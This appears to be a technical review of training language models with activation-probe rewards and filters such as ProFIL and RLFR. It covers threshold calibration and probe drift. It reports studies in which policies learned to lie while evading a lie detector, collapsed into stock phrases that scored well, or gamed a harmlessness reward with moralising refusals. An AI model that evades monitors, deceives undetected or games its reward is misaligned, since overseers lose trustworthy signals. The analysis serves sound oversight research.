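**Multiplying by the verifier.** The reward is the verifier's score times the probe's. The verifier gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns at most 0.1. When training started from the weaker model, the collapse did not occur, and first-answer accuracy was 61.1 per cent, against 58.3 with the verifier alone. That difference is not statistically significant when each problem counts once.

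ProFIL's filter is a version of this product in which the probe's factor is either 0 or 1. The graded version still favours correct answers written in a style that the probe scores highly. Its effect also depends on how the update computes advantages. If four wrong answers earn 0.09, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.01, the method that Yeung and Ramaswamy used, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, gives the highest-scoring answer an advantage of only 0.053. GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation, would give it 1.41, so the probe would have its full influence on puzzles that the policy never solves. A verifier that gives all wrong answers exactly 0 avoids this.

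**Selecting rollouts.** The policy generates eight rollouts, and only the four with the highest probe scores affect the update. The verifier still supplies their rewards. Accuracy was 59.8 per cent, again not a significant gain. The average number of answers per rollout fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which Yeung and Ramaswamy describe as learning to commit early. But an average of 0.91 means at least 9 per cent of the rollouts contained no answer.

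**Using the probe as a baseline.** A baseline is the number subtracted from a rollout's reward to get its advantage. Yeung and Ramaswamy suggest using the average probe score of the *other* rollouts in the group. If a correct rollout has a reward of 1 and the other three rollouts have probe scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, the correct rollout's advantage is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43.

This gives the policy no reason to raise its probe score. For a baseline b that does not depend on the rollout itself, the average effect on the update is

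b · Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b · ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

where π(y) is the probability of output y. The sum of all the probabilities is always 1, so it cannot change. A good baseline only makes the updates less noisy. The argument fails if the rollout's own probe score enters the baseline, because the policy could then gain by lowering that score. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this method but did not compare it with ordinary training, so its safety rests on the derivation and its usefulness is unknown.

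### What separates the successes from the failure

Probe accuracy does not explain the difference. The Countdown probe was the most accurate, while Wolf and colleagues' probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative examples) of only 0.59 to 0.66, where chance is 0.5. All of these figures are for outputs produced before training with the probe began.

Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that results get worse as the probe gains more influence over the update. That fits their experiments, but RLFR and the task generators gave the probe a great deal of influence and still improved. Both added checks that the probe could not override, for legibility and specificity in RLFR and for validity in the task generators. These checks rule out some shortcuts to a high score, but they don't test the property the probe is meant to measure, since a legible correction can be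 false and a valid puzzle can be far too easy.

Another possible explanation is how easily each model could raise its reward through the intended behaviour. Gemma could retract a doubtful claim, which it already knew how to do, and a generator could avoid trivial puzzles. The very small model trained on Countdown had to get better at arithmetic, and stock phrases were much easier to learn. Prasad and colleagues similarly say that the behaviour they wanted was easier to learn than a way to evade the probe, though this could change with more optimisation.

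On this view, the difference is one of degree. Gemma's outputs shifted to retractions when those were the easiest way to get a high score, and the generator's outputs shifted to puzzles about sorting. These shortcuts overlapped with the intended goal, and the researchers could limit them with λ or a second probe.

The three settings differ in too many other ways to confirm this. The Countdown model was 8 to 54 times smaller than the others. Its penalty for moving away from the original model had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.02 in RLFR and 0.05 or 0.1 for the mathematics and code generators. A weak penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the software generator had none and still improved, though over only 30 steps. Yeung and Ramaswamy also kept updating the copy of the model that their probe read to match the latest policy, whereas the other two studies kept that copy fixed.

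The best evidence comes from two runs in the Countdown study that shared a starting model, a probe and training settings. First-answer accuracy ended at 7.3 per cent when the probe score was the whole reward, and at 61.1 per cent (on a slightly different set of problems) when the verifier was added as a multiplier. This is strong evidence that the verifier prevented the collapse in this puzzle, but the same fix can't be used for tasks without a verifier, which RLFR was designed for.

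## Which model's activations the probe reads

During reinforcement learning, a probe can read activations from the policy, whose weights change with every update, or from a frozen copy of the base model that processes the policy's finished text. ProFIL, RLFR and the task generators of Wolf and colleagues all use a frozen copy. The Countdown study used a copy that changed along with the policy.

Prasad and colleagues state that RLFR computes its training rewards from the base model's activations, and they name the model's frozen parameters as their safeguard against evasion. *Drop the Act* wrongly describes RLFR as probing the policy during training, and presents the frozen copy as ProFIL's key departure from it. The error may come from RLFR's finished system, which does run the probes on the trained policy.

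### A score that depends only on the text

Let y be a rollout's text, f the probe, h₀(y) the base model's activations on that text, and h_θ(y) the activations of a policy with weights θ. The two possible scores are

- reading the policy: s = f(h_θ(y))
- reading a frozen copy: s = f(h₀(y))

The weights θ appear only in the first. Suppose the policy writes the same solution to the egg problem, word for word, before training and again after 400 updates. A probe that reads the frozen copy gives it the same score both times, because the text, the base model and the probe are all unchanged. If the probe reads the policy instead, the score might drop from 0.6 to 0.3 because the policy's weights have changed.

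When the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the policy can change its score only by writing different text. This restriction matters because models can learn to lower a monitor's score while continuing the behaviour. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this for a fixed probe reading a model that changes during training.

An experiment by Wolf and colleagues shows that the probe's score depends little on the policy's internals. They kept their probe and the frozen Qwen model it reads, but trained a model from another developer, Mistral, to write the tasks. After 30 steps, the share of Mistral's code puzzles in the target difficulty range had risen from 5.2 to 9.6 per cent. The share of its mathematics problems in that range had risen from 7.4 to 26.4 per cent, though the problems became less varied. A Phi model improved less on code puzzles.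 The probe never read Mistral's activations, so its score must have depended on properties of the text.

A frozen copy does not stop the policy from finding bad text that scores well. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an RLFR-style reward from a frozen model, intended to make answers less harmful. The trained Llama model's activations stayed close to the original's, with vector lengths within 3 per cent. But with extended training, its answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores but were of little use. In ProFIL, the equivalent would be reasoning that scores low but is no more faithful than before. The Countdown collapse also involved a shift in the text towards stock phrases, so a frozen copy might not have prevented it.

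Freezing also affects what the score means. ProFIL's labels record when the *base model* could first give the right answer, so the probe measures surplus reasoning by the base model's standard. Suppose the base model needs two of the egg problem's four steps to reach 10 dollars, but the trained policy has improved enough to need only one. The frozen score would reflect the two steps after the base model's commitment point, not the three after the policy's. If training makes a policy much more capable, the frozen score will understate how much of the text the policy no longer needs.

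### Drift in the activations and in the text

Reinforcement learning changes both the policy's activations and its text. Both changes affect a probe that reads the policy, but only the change in text affects a probe that reads a frozen copy.

Reinforcement learning often changes a model's activations only slightly. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared models on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical representations. Models trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 against their base model, while models trained to similar accuracy by imitating examples scored 0.56. In a preliminary run for *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), reinforcement learning changed the activations so little that the AUROC of a probe trained on the base model moved by at most 0.002. The paper excludes these models from its main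 results because they changed too little to test whether a probe still works after a model changes.

The model changes more in other runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked which internal features were active during training, and their overlap with the base model's fell steadily from 1.0 to 0.716. The largest change in any one feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20 and 0.060 at layer 27. If ProFIL's models drift in the same pattern, its probes, which use layers 13 to 21, might have lost little accuracy even on the changing policy.

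A fixed cutoff can fail long before the probe stops ranking examples well. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a linear probe to a base model to recognise whether a problem's answer was derivable, then applied the probe unchanged to policies trained with a verifier's reward. In ten runs that collapsed, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99. A positive score was supposed to mean "derivable", but underivable problems now averaged between +2 and +13, which put them on the wrong side of the cutoff. Derivable problems averaged +22 to +27, so the order was still mostly right. The probe played no part in the reward, so the policies were under no pressure to evade it.

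ProFIL compares its probe's scores with a fixed threshold, so the same kind of shift would matter if the probe read the policy's activations. Recalibration can correct the shift. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) ran the same text through a model before and after further training, and fitted a simple map (a matrix and a constant) from one set of activations to the other. The map required no new labels and restored the probe's performance in all nine cases. The paper concludes that anyone who uses probes to monitor a model during training needs an explicit recalibration procedure.

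A frozen copy makes that procedure unnecessary, but it doesn't protect against drift in the text. ProFIL trained its probe on chains of thought that the base model wrote. If the policy later writes in a style the base model rarely used, the probe has to extrapolate beyond the text its boundary was fitted to, and keeping that boundary stable doesn't help. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained once can degrade as the policy drifts, and they consider their generator's shift to sorting puzzles one consequence.

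The direct remedy is to retrain the probe on newly labeled text. ProFIL could get the labels by forced answering on recent rollouts, and training a probe takes little compute compared with a reinforcement learning run. But retraining would change the reward partway through the run, so scores from before and after would not be comparable.

### What a frozen copy costs

The frozen copy doesn't learn, so it needs only forward passes, in which text goes through the layers once. But it has to process every rollout in full, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes can take a lot of compute at scale. ProFIL samples eight rollouts per prompt, so scoring adds eight forward passes per prompt.

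The copy takes up memory as well. Eight billion parameters at two bytes each come to 16 gigabytes. Several things could reduce these costs:

- The probe for the Llama model needs nothing beyond layer 19, so the forward pass could stop there and skip the remaining 13 of 32 layers.
- Many runs already keep a frozen reference model to penalise the policy for moving too far away. If it is the same base model, one forward pass could serve both purposes.
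- Some runs train only small added matrices and leave the original weights alone, as Wolf and colleagues did for code and mathematics. Switching the additions off gives the base model back without a second set of weights.

### Checks on ProFIL's and RLFR's probes

*Drop the Act* tests whether ProFIL's probe stays accurate on programming problems. It compares the frozen probe's scores with labels from forced answering, using rollouts from before, during and after training. The AUROC was 1.000 every time. The paper concludes that the policy learned to write less post-commitment text rather than to shift its activations across the probe's boundary.

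The second half of that conclusion follows from the design, because the policy's own activations never reach the probe. The check can only test for drift in the text, and its result of 1.000 is not very reassuring, because a probe would normally do somewhat worse on text from a changed model, and this one did much better than its original 0.928. At 0.928, the probe puts about 7 in every 100 pairs of a positive and a negative example in the wrong order. At 1.000, rounded to three decimals, it does so for at most 1 in 2,000.

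*Drop the Act* does not explain the improvement from 0.928 to 1.000. Perhaps the check ranked whole rollouts, whereas the 0.928 refers to single steps. Rollouts would be easier to rank because averaging over many steps cancels some of the errors. A more worrying possibility is that the probe's own scores entered the labels, which would guarantee a perfect result. The 1.000 is weak evidence until the discrepancy is explained.

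Even a sound AUROC of 1.000 would not test the threshold, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It would be more useful to take rollouts with mostly post-commitment steps and measure what share of them the filter still catches at several points during training.

A second check applies another probe to the trained policy. *Drop the Act* reports that this probe agrees with the frozen one on rollouts from both plain GRPO and ProFIL, and takes the agreement as support for the frozen probe's measurements. If ProFIL had only made the padding undetectable to the frozen probe, the second probe might have found more of it. The evidence is weaker if only the probes' averages match, because they could still flag different rollouts. A second probe trained on the same kind of label would also have the same labelling errors.

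In use, RLFR chooses the best of 32 responses by probe score. Keeping a frozen copy of the base model for the reward probes to read would double the number of parameters in memory, so Prasad and colleagues tested whether the probes could read the trained policy's activations instead. The policy fixed or properly retracted essentially the same share of false claims with either model's activations.

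This comparison uses one random seed and tests only whether the probes pick equally good responses, not whether their scores stayed the same. The policy's rewards had always come from the frozen copy, so training had never directly rewarded a change in the policy's own activations. The result therefore supports switching to the policy's activations after training, but it doesn't show that RLFR could have used them during training.

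The probes that detect false claims also ran on the trained policy. At a fixed threshold of 0.7, 85 per cent of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56 per cent of all false claims. Prasad and colleagues give no matching figures for the frozen copy, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from drift.

### When training with a lie detector reduced lying

None of these policies had much to gain from deceiving the probe. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied policies that did. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations, each with background facts, a user's question, one truthful response and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response admits the incident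 and the deceptive one denies it.

The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of a Llama model, trained on 5 per cent of the examples. Simulated labellers used its output to choose between the two responses. According to FAR.AI's summary, *Avoiding AI Deception*, the labellers preferred a lie to the truth 73 per cent of the time if the detector missed the lie, but preferred the truth 88 per cent of the time if it caught the lie. An undetected lie was therefore the most rewarding response. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged how often the trained policies lied.

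The detector read the original model's activations, as ProFIL's probe does. Some policies still learned to lie undetected, so reading activations from a frozen model does not prevent evasion on its own. The outcome depended mainly on three conditions.

Under GRPO, the detection rate, meaning the share of lies that the detector catches, had a very large effect on how often the policy lied. The policy lied in 8 per cent of its responses when the detector caught 95 per cent of lies, and in 93 per cent when it caught 57 per cent. In FAR.AI's summary, policies lied less than 25 per cent of the time when the detection rate was above 80 per cent, and more than 85 per cent of the time when it was between 60 and 70 per cent. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a sensitive detector leaves too few undetected lies in the data for the policy to learn from. However, raising the detection rate from 68 to about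 91 per cent also increased the share of truthful responses wrongly flagged as lies from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, here the model before GRPO, also helped when it was strong. With a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, raising its weight from 0 to 0.5 reduced lying from a peak of 95 per cent to as little as 25 per cent. With the detector that caught about 91 per cent, the penalty's weight made much less difference.

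The third condition was off-policy training, in which the model learns from existing responses rather than its own. Cundy and Gleave used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The DPO policy lied in 15 per cent of its responses at a detection rate of 82 per cent, and in less than 25 per cent at realistic detection rates. GRPO samples several responses to each question and learns which receive the highest reward, so it has far more opportunity to find lies the detector misses.

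ProFIL meets these conditions only in part. It uses GRPO, and *Drop the Act* reports no detection rate at ProFIL's thresholds. ProFIL also applies the probe directly to each rollout, whereas Cundy and Gleave's GRPO policies learned from a reward model that only approximated the labels. When Cundy and Gleave trained that reward model on the exact rewards, the policies generally lied more.

However, ProFIL gives its policy a much weaker incentive to evade the probe. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, an undetected lie earned more than the truth, whereas a correct ProFIL rollout with undetected padding earns the same as one without padding. The policy has a reason to avoid high probe scores, but no direct reason to keep the padding. The high evasion rates in the lie-detector study therefore show that GRPO can find ways to evade a probe, but they are a poor estimate of how often ProFIL's policies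 do so.

Cundy and Gleave also recommend a separate monitor that plays no part in training, and their results suggest a simple additional check. The policy that lied in 93 per cent of its responses kept nearly all of them below the detector's cutoff, but many still scored well above truthful responses to the same questions. One could run a similar comparison for ProFIL, between the scores of kept rollouts and those of chains that contain no padding according to forced answering. A cluster of kept rollouts just below the threshold would be a reason to examine them by hand.

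## Setting the threshold for each task domain

The training threshold τ determines how much reasoning a correct rollout can contain after the commitment point and still keep its reward. Parekh and Goyal set τ by hand, using 0.2 for LiveCodeBench and 0.5 for GSM8K, ToolUse and MMLU-Redux.

### What a value of τ allows

A perfect probe would give 1 to every step after the commitment point and 0 to every other step. The average score for a chain of T steps with commitment point c would then be (T − c) / T, the share of steps after the commitment point. The filter would remove a ten-step chain with five or more steps after that point at τ = 0.5, or two or more at τ = 0.2.

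Because τ limits the share of surplus steps, short chains can contain fewer of them. At τ = 0.2, a single closing restatement removes a correct chain of five steps, while a chain of 30 steps can contain five surplus steps and keep its reward. Programming chains are long, so this matters less on LiveCodeBench than it would on GSM8K.

Real probes rarely give scores of exactly 0 or 1, and this changes what τ means. Suppose a probe gives 0.15 to steps before the commitment point and 0.75 to steps after it. If a share x of the steps come after that point, the average score is 0.15 + 0.6x. A threshold of 0.5 then removes a rollout only when x reaches 58 per cent, while a threshold of 0.2 removes it when x reaches 8 per cent. If the early steps scored 0.2 instead of 0.15, the lower threshold would remove every rollout, even those with no surplus steps. The effect of a low threshold therefore depends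 heavily on how close to zero the probe scores ordinary reasoning.

### The reason given for 0.2

The filter removes rollouts that score τ or more, so lowering τ can only remove more of them. If a group has two correct rollouts with average scores of 0.3 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 removes one and a threshold of 0.2 removes both. Parekh and Goyal are therefore wrong to argue, in the first version of their paper, that domains with sparse rewards need a smaller τ to keep the filter from removing the few correct rollouts.

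The revised paper says that a smaller τ filters more and that the value of 0.2 was selected empirically. It doesn't otherwise justify the value, though 0.2 may still be a good choice. A stricter filter might make sense where padding is common, and by the probe's measure, padding is much more common in programming than on GSM8K or MMLU-Redux. But it is even more common on ToolUse, which has a looser τ of 0.5.

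The exact threshold may not have mattered much at the start of training. Parekh and Goyal found that most programming rollouts from plain GRPO had a share of post-commitment steps either below 0.1 or above 0.5, with few in between, so any threshold in that range would remove nearly the same rollouts. However, their simulation of an adaptive threshold suggests that more rollouts fall in that range later in training.

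### The adaptive schedule

Parekh and Goyal propose replacing the hand-set values with a formula that adjusts τ during training:

τ = 0.20 + (0.50 − 0.20) · clip((r̄ − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), 0, 1)

Here r̄ is a moving average of the reward, and "clip" limits the fraction to between 0 and 1. Both differences are 0.30, so they cancel, and the formula simplifies to τ = r̄ + 0.10 when r̄ is between 0.10 and 0.40. A mean reward of 0.11 gives a threshold of 0.21, and 0.18 gives 0.28.

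They applied the formula to saved checkpoints from LiveCodeBench, using each checkpoint's accuracy in place of the mean reward. The table shows the two checkpoints for which they report filter rates.

| Training step | Accuracy | Adaptive τ | Removed at adaptive τ | Removed at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 11% | 0.21 | at least 59% | 59% |
| 440 | 18% | 0.28 | 21% | 13% |

The "at least 59%" figure is a lower bound inferred from the rate at τ = 0.5. At step 440, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.28 raises the share of rollouts removed from 13% to 21%, so more than a third of the rollouts removed at 0.28 score between the two thresholds.

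The schedule therefore sets its strictest threshold when correct rollouts are rarest, at 11 per cent accuracy, where a group of eight contains fewer than one correct rollout on average. The filter probably also filters out a larger share of correct rollouts than of wrong ones. Among programming rollouts from plain GRPO, about 33 per cent were correct in the third with the most post-commitment text, compared with about 9 per cent in the third with the least.

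Only part of the difference between the two checkpoints comes from the schedule. The share of removed rollouts also fell at a fixed threshold of 0.5, from 59 to 13 per cent, because the later checkpoint's text scored lower.

To protect rare correct rollouts, the threshold would have to fall as r̄ rises. For example, τ = 0.60 − r̄ would give 0.49 at step 320 and 0.42 at step 440, becoming stricter as the policy improved. No one has tested this version, and Parekh and Goyal leave training with their own schedule to future work. Their simulation shows how many rollouts a threshold would remove from a finished checkpoint, but a policy trained with that threshold would have received different updates and reached different checkpoints. Someone also still has to set the schedule's four constants by hand.

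### Choosing τ from labelled chains

A more systematic method starts from chains that forced answering has already labelled. The designer sets a limit on surplus steps, such as half the chain. Correct chains above that limit count as padded, and the other correct chains count as acceptable. Wrong chains can be left out because they have no reward for the filter to remove.

Each point on the ROC curve corresponds to a possible τ, with a detection rate (the share of padded chains it removes) and a false-positive rate (the share of acceptable chains it removes). The designer decides how high a false-positive rate the training run can tolerate and finds the τ that produces it. With 200 acceptable chains and a limit of 5 per cent, the filter may remove ten of them, so the designer sets τ just above the eleventh-highest average score among those chains. The designer then uses the detection rate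 at that τ to judge whether the filter is worth using.

A probe with a high AUROC still needs this step. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested activation probes as alarms for language-model agents. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted by an attacker. At a threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did so.

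The number of labelled chains limits how low a false-positive rate the designer can guarantee. If the true rate at some threshold is 5 per cent, the chance that none of m acceptable chains reaches that threshold is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5 per cent at m = 59. With fewer than 59 acceptable chains, the designer cannot show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is 5 per cent or less, even by setting the threshold above all of their scores. For a limit of 10 per cent, the minimum is 29. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent negative cases, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

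LiveCodeBench could easily supply too few correct chains. ProFIL's test set has 131 problems, and the model trained with plain GRPO solved about 21 per cent of them with one answer per problem. That yields 28 correct chains, one too few even for the 10 per cent limit, and some of those are padded. Sampling more rollouts would help only if it produced correct chains on more problems, because eight rollouts of the same problem tend to resemble one another and so do not count as eight independent chains.

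The designer also has to measure errors on whole rollouts, since the filter acts on rollouts. Gao describes a monitor with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at each of ten independent checks. If one alarm is enough to stop a task, the monitor stops 40 per cent of safe tasks. ProFIL averages its step scores, so its errors don't accumulate this way, but the false-positive rate for steps still doesn't determine the false-positive rate for rollouts.

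A separate check is whether the step scores are calibrated. If 50 per cent of the steps that score about 0.3 come after the commitment point, the average score understates the surplus, and a threshold of 0.5 allows more padding than it appears to. A common correction multiplies each step's logit by one number and adds another, with both fitted to labelled steps. The steps' ranking by score stays the same as long as the multiplier is positive.

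A threshold taken from the ROC curve doesn't require calibrated scores, because it depends only on how rollouts rank. Calibration is useful when τ is meant to represent a share of steps, or when designers want the same τ to mean the same thing in two domains. ProFIL applies a threshold of 0.5 to three separate probes on two base models. Parekh and Goyal report each probe's AUROC but not its false-positive rate at 0.5, so the three filters may differ greatly in strictness. Even with good calibration, one cutoff does not suit every case. Boppana and colleagues, for example, used different confidence cutoffs for easy and hard questions.

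### How often a removal is right

A filter with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time if padded chains are rare. Suppose it removes 90 per cent of padded chains and 5 per cent of acceptable ones. The results for 1,000 correct chains depend on how many are padded:

| Padded chains | Padded chains removed | Acceptable chains removed | Share of removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
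| 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| 80 | 72 | 46 | 61% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

Every row uses the same probe and threshold. ProFIL's domains cover a similar range. After plain GRPO, its probes classify about 27 per cent of the evaluated programming output as post-commitment, but less than 2 per cent on GSM8K and MMLU-Redux. If those probes had the error rates in this example, most of the correct rollouts removed on those two benchmarks would be acceptable.

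Such mistakes do limited harm if they are random, since the update loses some good examples and becomes noisier. They do more harm if the wrongly removed rollouts share a feature. For example, a probe that gives high scores to a final arithmetic check would keep removing rollouts that contain one, and the policy could learn to stop checking.

The base rate also changes during a run. If training reduces the share of padded chains from 30 to 8 per cent, the share of correct removals falls from 89 to 61 per cent, even if the probe stays equally accurate. A threshold that suits the start of training may therefore be too low by the end.

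Raising τ reduces false positives but makes the probe miss more padding. To keep 89 per cent of removals right when only 2 per cent of chains are padded, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5 to about 0.24 per cent, assuming the detection rate could stay at 90 per cent. Establishing a rate that low would take about 1,250 acceptable chains, by the calculation used above for 59 chains.

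Prasad and colleagues set a strict threshold of 0.7 for RLFR's false-claim probe, with little tuning. With corrections inserted, an answer contained about 59 claims, roughly ten of them false. The probe flagged 56 per cent of the false claims (its recall), and 85 per cent of the claims it flagged were false (its precision). These figures imply that it flagged only about 2 per cent of the claims that were not false.

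That precision depends on how often Gemma makes false claims. If only 2 per cent of the claims were false and the probe's error rates stayed the same, precision would be a little over a third. A false positive in RLFR makes the policy reconsider a true claim, while one in ProFIL cancels the reward of a good rollout.

### Moving a threshold to another domain

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) evaluates detectors of attempts to bypass a model's safety training. It uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false-positive rate on new kinds of harmless text. Several recent studies measured this ability, and their results vary widely.

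The type of text alone can change how often a probe fires. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) used a threshold that 10 per cent of general text should exceed, but 3.8 per cent of number-heavy answers and 12.7 per cent of chat instructions exceeded it. A threshold based on prose might therefore be too lenient for arithmetic.

Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method for approving the opening part of a chain of thought while limiting the risk that it contains an error. With a target risk of 5 per cent, a scorer and threshold fitted on arithmetic problems gave a risk of 14.8 per cent on GSM8K, while those fitted on GSM8K gave 5.1 per cent on arithmetic. Testing only the transfer from GSM8K to arithmetic would have missed the failure.

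In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of a simple probe for violations of written rules, such as limits on storing personal data, in 20 regulatory domains. They set a threshold for 5 per cent false positives and applied it to other domains, where the median false positive rate was 7 per cent but the 95th percentile was 26 to 31 per cent. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, rose from 0.023 within a domain to 0.156 across domains. They conclude that users can keep the probe's direction but should reset the threshold for each domain.

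Resetting the threshold can take very little data. Sadhu and colleagues also tested Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, on the regulatory cases. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but at its original threshold its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) was only 0.158. Recalibrating the threshold with ten labelled pairs raised the F1 score to 0.804.

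If a probe ranks examples less accurately on a new type of data, a new threshold is not enough and the designer needs a better probe. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly on their original type of data, with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On 70 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860, and the old thresholds wrongly flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing new thresholds on labelled pairs still left an error of 0.229 to 0.329.

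ProFIL avoids part of this problem by training a separate probe for each domain. Parekh and Goyal ran one transfer test, applying the GSM8K probe to LiveCodeBench rollouts without further training. The probe also gave lower scores to the ProFIL policy than to the one trained with plain GRPO. They take this as a sign that the probe detects a feature of commitment common to both domains.

This result is encouraging, but the test of transfer is weak. It compares only the overall scores of two policies, and a probe could get that comparison right while misclassifying many individual rollouts. Both domains use the same Llama model, so the test does not cover a change of base model. It also provides no false-positive rate on programming, so it gives no evidence that GSM8K's threshold of 0.5 would remove the right LiveCodeBench rollouts.

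### A procedure for a new domain

The steps below are a recommendation. The studies above support several of them, but none tests the whole procedure.

1. Decide what share of post-commitment steps is too much, and write it down before looking at any probe scores.
2. Sample chains from the base model on problems that played no part in training the probe. Keep one correct chain per problem and label its steps by forced answering.
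3. Count the acceptable chains. For a false-positive limit of 5 per cent, collect at least 59, and preferably several hundred, because 59 may allow only a very high threshold that misses most padding.
4. Compute the AUROC on the averages of whole rollouts. If it is much lower than in the probe's original domain, retrain the probe before choosing a threshold.
5. Choose τ from the ROC curve at the false-positive limit, then check it on a second set of labelled chains.
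6. Use the share of padded chains in the domain to estimate how many removals would be right. If most would be wrong, train without the filter, since there is little padding to remove.
7. During training, log the share of *correct* rollouts that the filter removes. An overall filter rate can hide a large loss of correct rollouts where most answers are wrong.
8. At a few planned checkpoints, label a fresh sample of correct rollouts from the current policy and measure the false-positive rate again. If it exceeds the limit, raise τ and record the step at which it changed.

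## What the filter did to reasoning

Parekh and Goyal trained two policies in each of the four task domains, one with ProFIL and one with plain GRPO, and compared their reasoning on held-out problems. In programming, the probe detected much less post-commitment text with ProFIL. In the other three domains, the difference was small or the counts were too low to establish one.

### Models, data and training runs

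Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, and from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B for ToolUse and MMLU-Redux. This pairing followed the training set-ups and checkpoints already available. No domain has results for both models, so a difference between programming and tool use, for example, may be due to the difference between Llama and Qwen.

| Domain | Training problems | Test problems | Training length |
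|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7,440 | 500 | 3 passes through the data |
| LiveCodeBench | 920 | 131 | 3 passes |
| ToolUse | 4,046 | 68 | 3 passes |
| MMLU-Redux | 6,144 | 500 | 256 updates |

The training figure for MMLU-Redux is 6,144 questions, but the whole benchmark has only 5,700. The figure may count repeats, since 256 updates with 24 questions each would give exactly that total.

In each domain, the baseline differed from the filtered run only in lacking the filter. Both used the same starting model, data, optimiser, context limit and group size of eight. On programming problems, scoring one rollout for the filter took about 319 milliseconds, while the policy's forward and backward pass took about 533.

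These comparisons rest on eight training runs, one for each combination of domain and condition. The confidence intervals therefore reflect how much a figure might change with a different sample of test problems, but not how much it might change if the model were retrained with a different random seed.

### The performativity ratio

The main outcome is the performativity ratio, which is the share of a chain's units that are positive, averaged over all test chains. A unit is positive if the frozen probe's score for it reaches the evaluation cutoff η. The headline results use η = 0.9, and η affects only this measurement, not the training. The labelling procedure has a ratio of the same name, but that one is based on forced answering instead of probe scores.

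On GSM8K, LiveCodeBench and MMLU-Redux, the unit is the whole chain, which gets a single pooled score. Each chain counts as 0 or 1, and the ratio is the share of chains the probe flags. On ToolUse, the unit is one block of planning, so a chain with two positive blocks out of four has a ratio of 0.5.

A cutoff of 0.9 on a pooled score is strict. In the GSM8K chain of 11 steps, six come after the commitment point. If the pooled score is an average of step scores, as it is in the filter, even a perfect probe would give this chain 6/11, or 0.55. The chain would count as free of padding although more than half of its steps are surplus. The ratio can therefore be low even when there is a good deal of moderate padding.

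### Results in the four domains

| Domain | Ratio | Chains with a positive unit | Accuracy | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.006 → 0.000 | 3 → 0 of 500 | 0.778 → 0.830 | 2,351 → 1,895 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.267 → 0.076 | 35 → 10 of 131 | 0.214 → 0.183 | 12,382 → 11,875 |
| ToolUse | 0.527 → 0.468 | 66 → 58 of 68 | 0.529 → 0.559 | 1,248 → 1,018 |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.016 → 0.008 | 8 → 4 of 500 | 0.624 → 0.624 | 4,973 → 5,240 |

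The first figure in each cell is for plain GRPO and the second is for ProFIL. The counts follow from the published rates. All accuracies are for the final policy with greedy decoding.

The ratios with and without the filter are clearly separated only on LiveCodeBench, where the 95 per cent confidence intervals are 0.199 to 0.349 without it and 0.042 to 0.135 with it. The intervals overlap in the other three domains. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference, but the counts on GSM8K and MMLU-Redux are too small to show one. In the most favourable case for MMLU-Redux, the four questions with flagged chains after ProFIL were all among the original eight, so the filter cleared four chains and added none. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided 12.5 per cent of the time, and 25 per cent of the time for the three GSM8K chains. Parekh and Goyal summarise their results as a reduction of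 11 to 100 per cent, and the 100 per cent comes from those three chains.

The ToolUse result is harder to classify. The ratio fell by only 11 per cent, but the number of chains with no block flagged by the probe rose from 2 to 10 of 68, and the number with a single planning block rose from 1 to 8. If the filter had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 2 and 10 would occur about 3 per cent of the time. This is some evidence of a change, though 58 of the 68 chains still contained a flagged block. Some of those blocks may be necessary, because the ToolUse labels treat everything after the first completed tool call as surplus.

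The figure of 8 in 500 for MMLU-Redux looks surprisingly low given how early Boppana and colleagues could decode DeepSeek-R1's answers on the same benchmark. But their measure has no strict cutoff, and ProFIL started here from the distilled 7-billion-parameter version, whose answers Boppana and colleagues found harder to decode early. Such a model may have little for the filter to remove.

### Accuracy

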